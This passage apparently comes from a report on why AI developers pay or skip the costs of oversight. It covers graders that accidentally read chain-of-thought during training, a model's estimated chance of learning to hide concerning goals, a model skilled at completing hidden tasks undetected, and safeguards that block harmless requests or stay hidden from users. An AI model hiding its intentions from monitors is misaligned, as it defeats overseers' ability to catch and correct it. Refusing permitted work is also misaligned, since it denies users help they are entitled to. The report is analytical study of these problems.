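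OpenAI discovered its errors after building a system to detect them automatically. An affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in at least part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI concluded that this probably hadn't substantially harmed monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed but found that the evidence couldn't rule out subtle harm. The review estimated a chance of about 3% that the model had learned not to mention concerning goals. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much reinforcement learning it uses, because the figure is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how much training a small share represents.

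Cost alone doesn't explain these lapses. Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the 8% error in a few person-hours and set up a fairly reliable process to prevent it in a couple of person-weeks. A check of 100 random episodes would have found eight affected ones on average, with about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding none. The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller incident, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples.

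Redwood Research speculates that many groups built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. Anthropic's risk report also relied little on readable reasoning, so the company had less reason to keep reasoning readable. A measure that takes little money or effort can still fail if a developer sees little benefit in it.

Keeping graders away from reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. Redwood Research suspects that training on Anthropic models' answers has also affected their reasoning, and that this matters more than the accidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and completing hidden tasks undetected. Anthropic called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It had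 recently moved its main offline monitoring to a stronger model, and it released Mythos 5.1.

### Summaries instead of reasoning

If customers could read a model's reasoning, Baker and colleagues point out, the reasoning would have to comply with the developer's usage policies. Otherwise, a model might reveal how to make a dangerous chemical before refusing. But training the reasoning to comply could teach the model to hide harmful intentions. Developers can avoid this problem by not showing customers the reasoning, or by showing them only a summary written by another model.

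Summaries also make it harder for rivals to train models on the full reasoning, which may benefit the developer commercially. But customers and most outside researchers then can't check the original reasoning. Anthropic made an exception for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, by giving it access to Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning over 10 business days.

### Safeguards that customers notice

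Anthropic has been willing to reduce a product's performance to prevent misuse. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the version on general sale, has stricter safeguards. For cybersecurity, a probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines only the exchanges the probe flags. On most interfaces, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the requests the safeguards block. In cybersecurity tests, the safeguards blocked Fable 5.1 so consistently that it did about as well as Opus 4.8.

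The safeguards also block some harmless requests. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin while it worked to reduce these mistakes. Fable 5.1's safeguards make fewer of them than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to activate than Opus 5's.

A strong product can make customers more tolerant. Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent Fable 5 users to the weaker model, but he still thought it was very obviously the best model. In the decision rule, k is small when customers have no equally good alternative.

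Customers objected more strongly to a safeguard they couldn't see. Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with measures that made it less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid accelerating other developers, so the measures may also have served its commercial interests. Willison reports that after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible, but kept the restriction. Anthropic revised the description in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 within two days of the launch.

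Customers can't tell whether a developer applies its safeguards everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's protections that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

Developers can also relax the commitments in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Such a clause limits how much business a careful company can lose, but it also lets a less careful rival lower the standard.

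Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy raised the level of biological capability a model must reach to cross one of the policy's risk thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called this another weakening of the policy and objected that the model's system card described it as a clarification.

### Making every developer pay

According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Paul Christiano distinguishes between reducing the alignment tax and getting developers to pay it, either by persuading them individually or by helping them coordinate.

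Regulators can require every developer to pay. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers under the AI Act, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

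In the invented example, a single fine of 3% would be $30 million, less than the $80 million the developer would lose if it were the only one to pay the tax. Losing the European market would be a stronger threat, since the developer would lose $250 million a year if a quarter of its revenue came from Europe. But if the Commission enforced the same requirement on all developers, this developer would gain $20 million by complying, even without the threat of a fine.

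These powers would spread the cost of oversight only if the Commission required properties that aid it, such as readable reasoning. Developers already do some work to comply with shared rules. Anthropic, for example, uses one framework to meet both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

Developers could instead agree among themselves to pay, but this might break competition law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman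 had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, but an agreement to adopt a costly oversight property could face a similar legal challenge. If all developers agreed to accept a 10% added cost and passed it on to customers, the customers could see this as an agreement to raise prices. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

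Companies can still make it easier to compare how monitorable their models are without agreeing on prices or schedules. Guan and colleagues released many of OpenAI's monitorability tests partly so that other developers could report their own results. If customers or regulators expected those results, developers would have more to gain from keeping their models' reasoning monitorable.

Governments can also subsidise oversight. Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* that tax policy could encourage safer AI. A tax credit of more than $80 million would make it worthwhile for the developer in the example to pay alone. The government would have to ensure it was paying for real improvements, since Eyal and Arbel complain that current safety investment consists of paltry budgets and "safety-washing initiatives".

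### Whether legibility sells itself

Developers may need less outside pressure if customers want work they can check. Anthropic promotes Fable 5.2 partly by reporting that testers found its communication clearer. DeepSeek kept its language-consistency reward to help readers. The complaints about Fable 5's hidden safeguard suggest that customers want to know when a model is holding back.

In all three cases, customers could see the property or learn about it, but customers of AI developers can't easily tell whether a grader read a model's reasoning during training. They may also mistake clear writing for correct work, so demand for readable text won't necessarily produce text that exposes errors. Many users of coding agents turn on automatic approval, which suggests they value speed more than the chance to check each action.

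Benchmarks that don't penalise wrong answers can also hide the value of honesty from buyers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The commercial case for legibility is strongest when the buyer has to check the work and pays for the time spent checking. Suppose an answer costs $1 and an employee spends $20 worth of time checking it. If a more legible answer takes half as long to check, the buyer saves money even if that answer costs $10.
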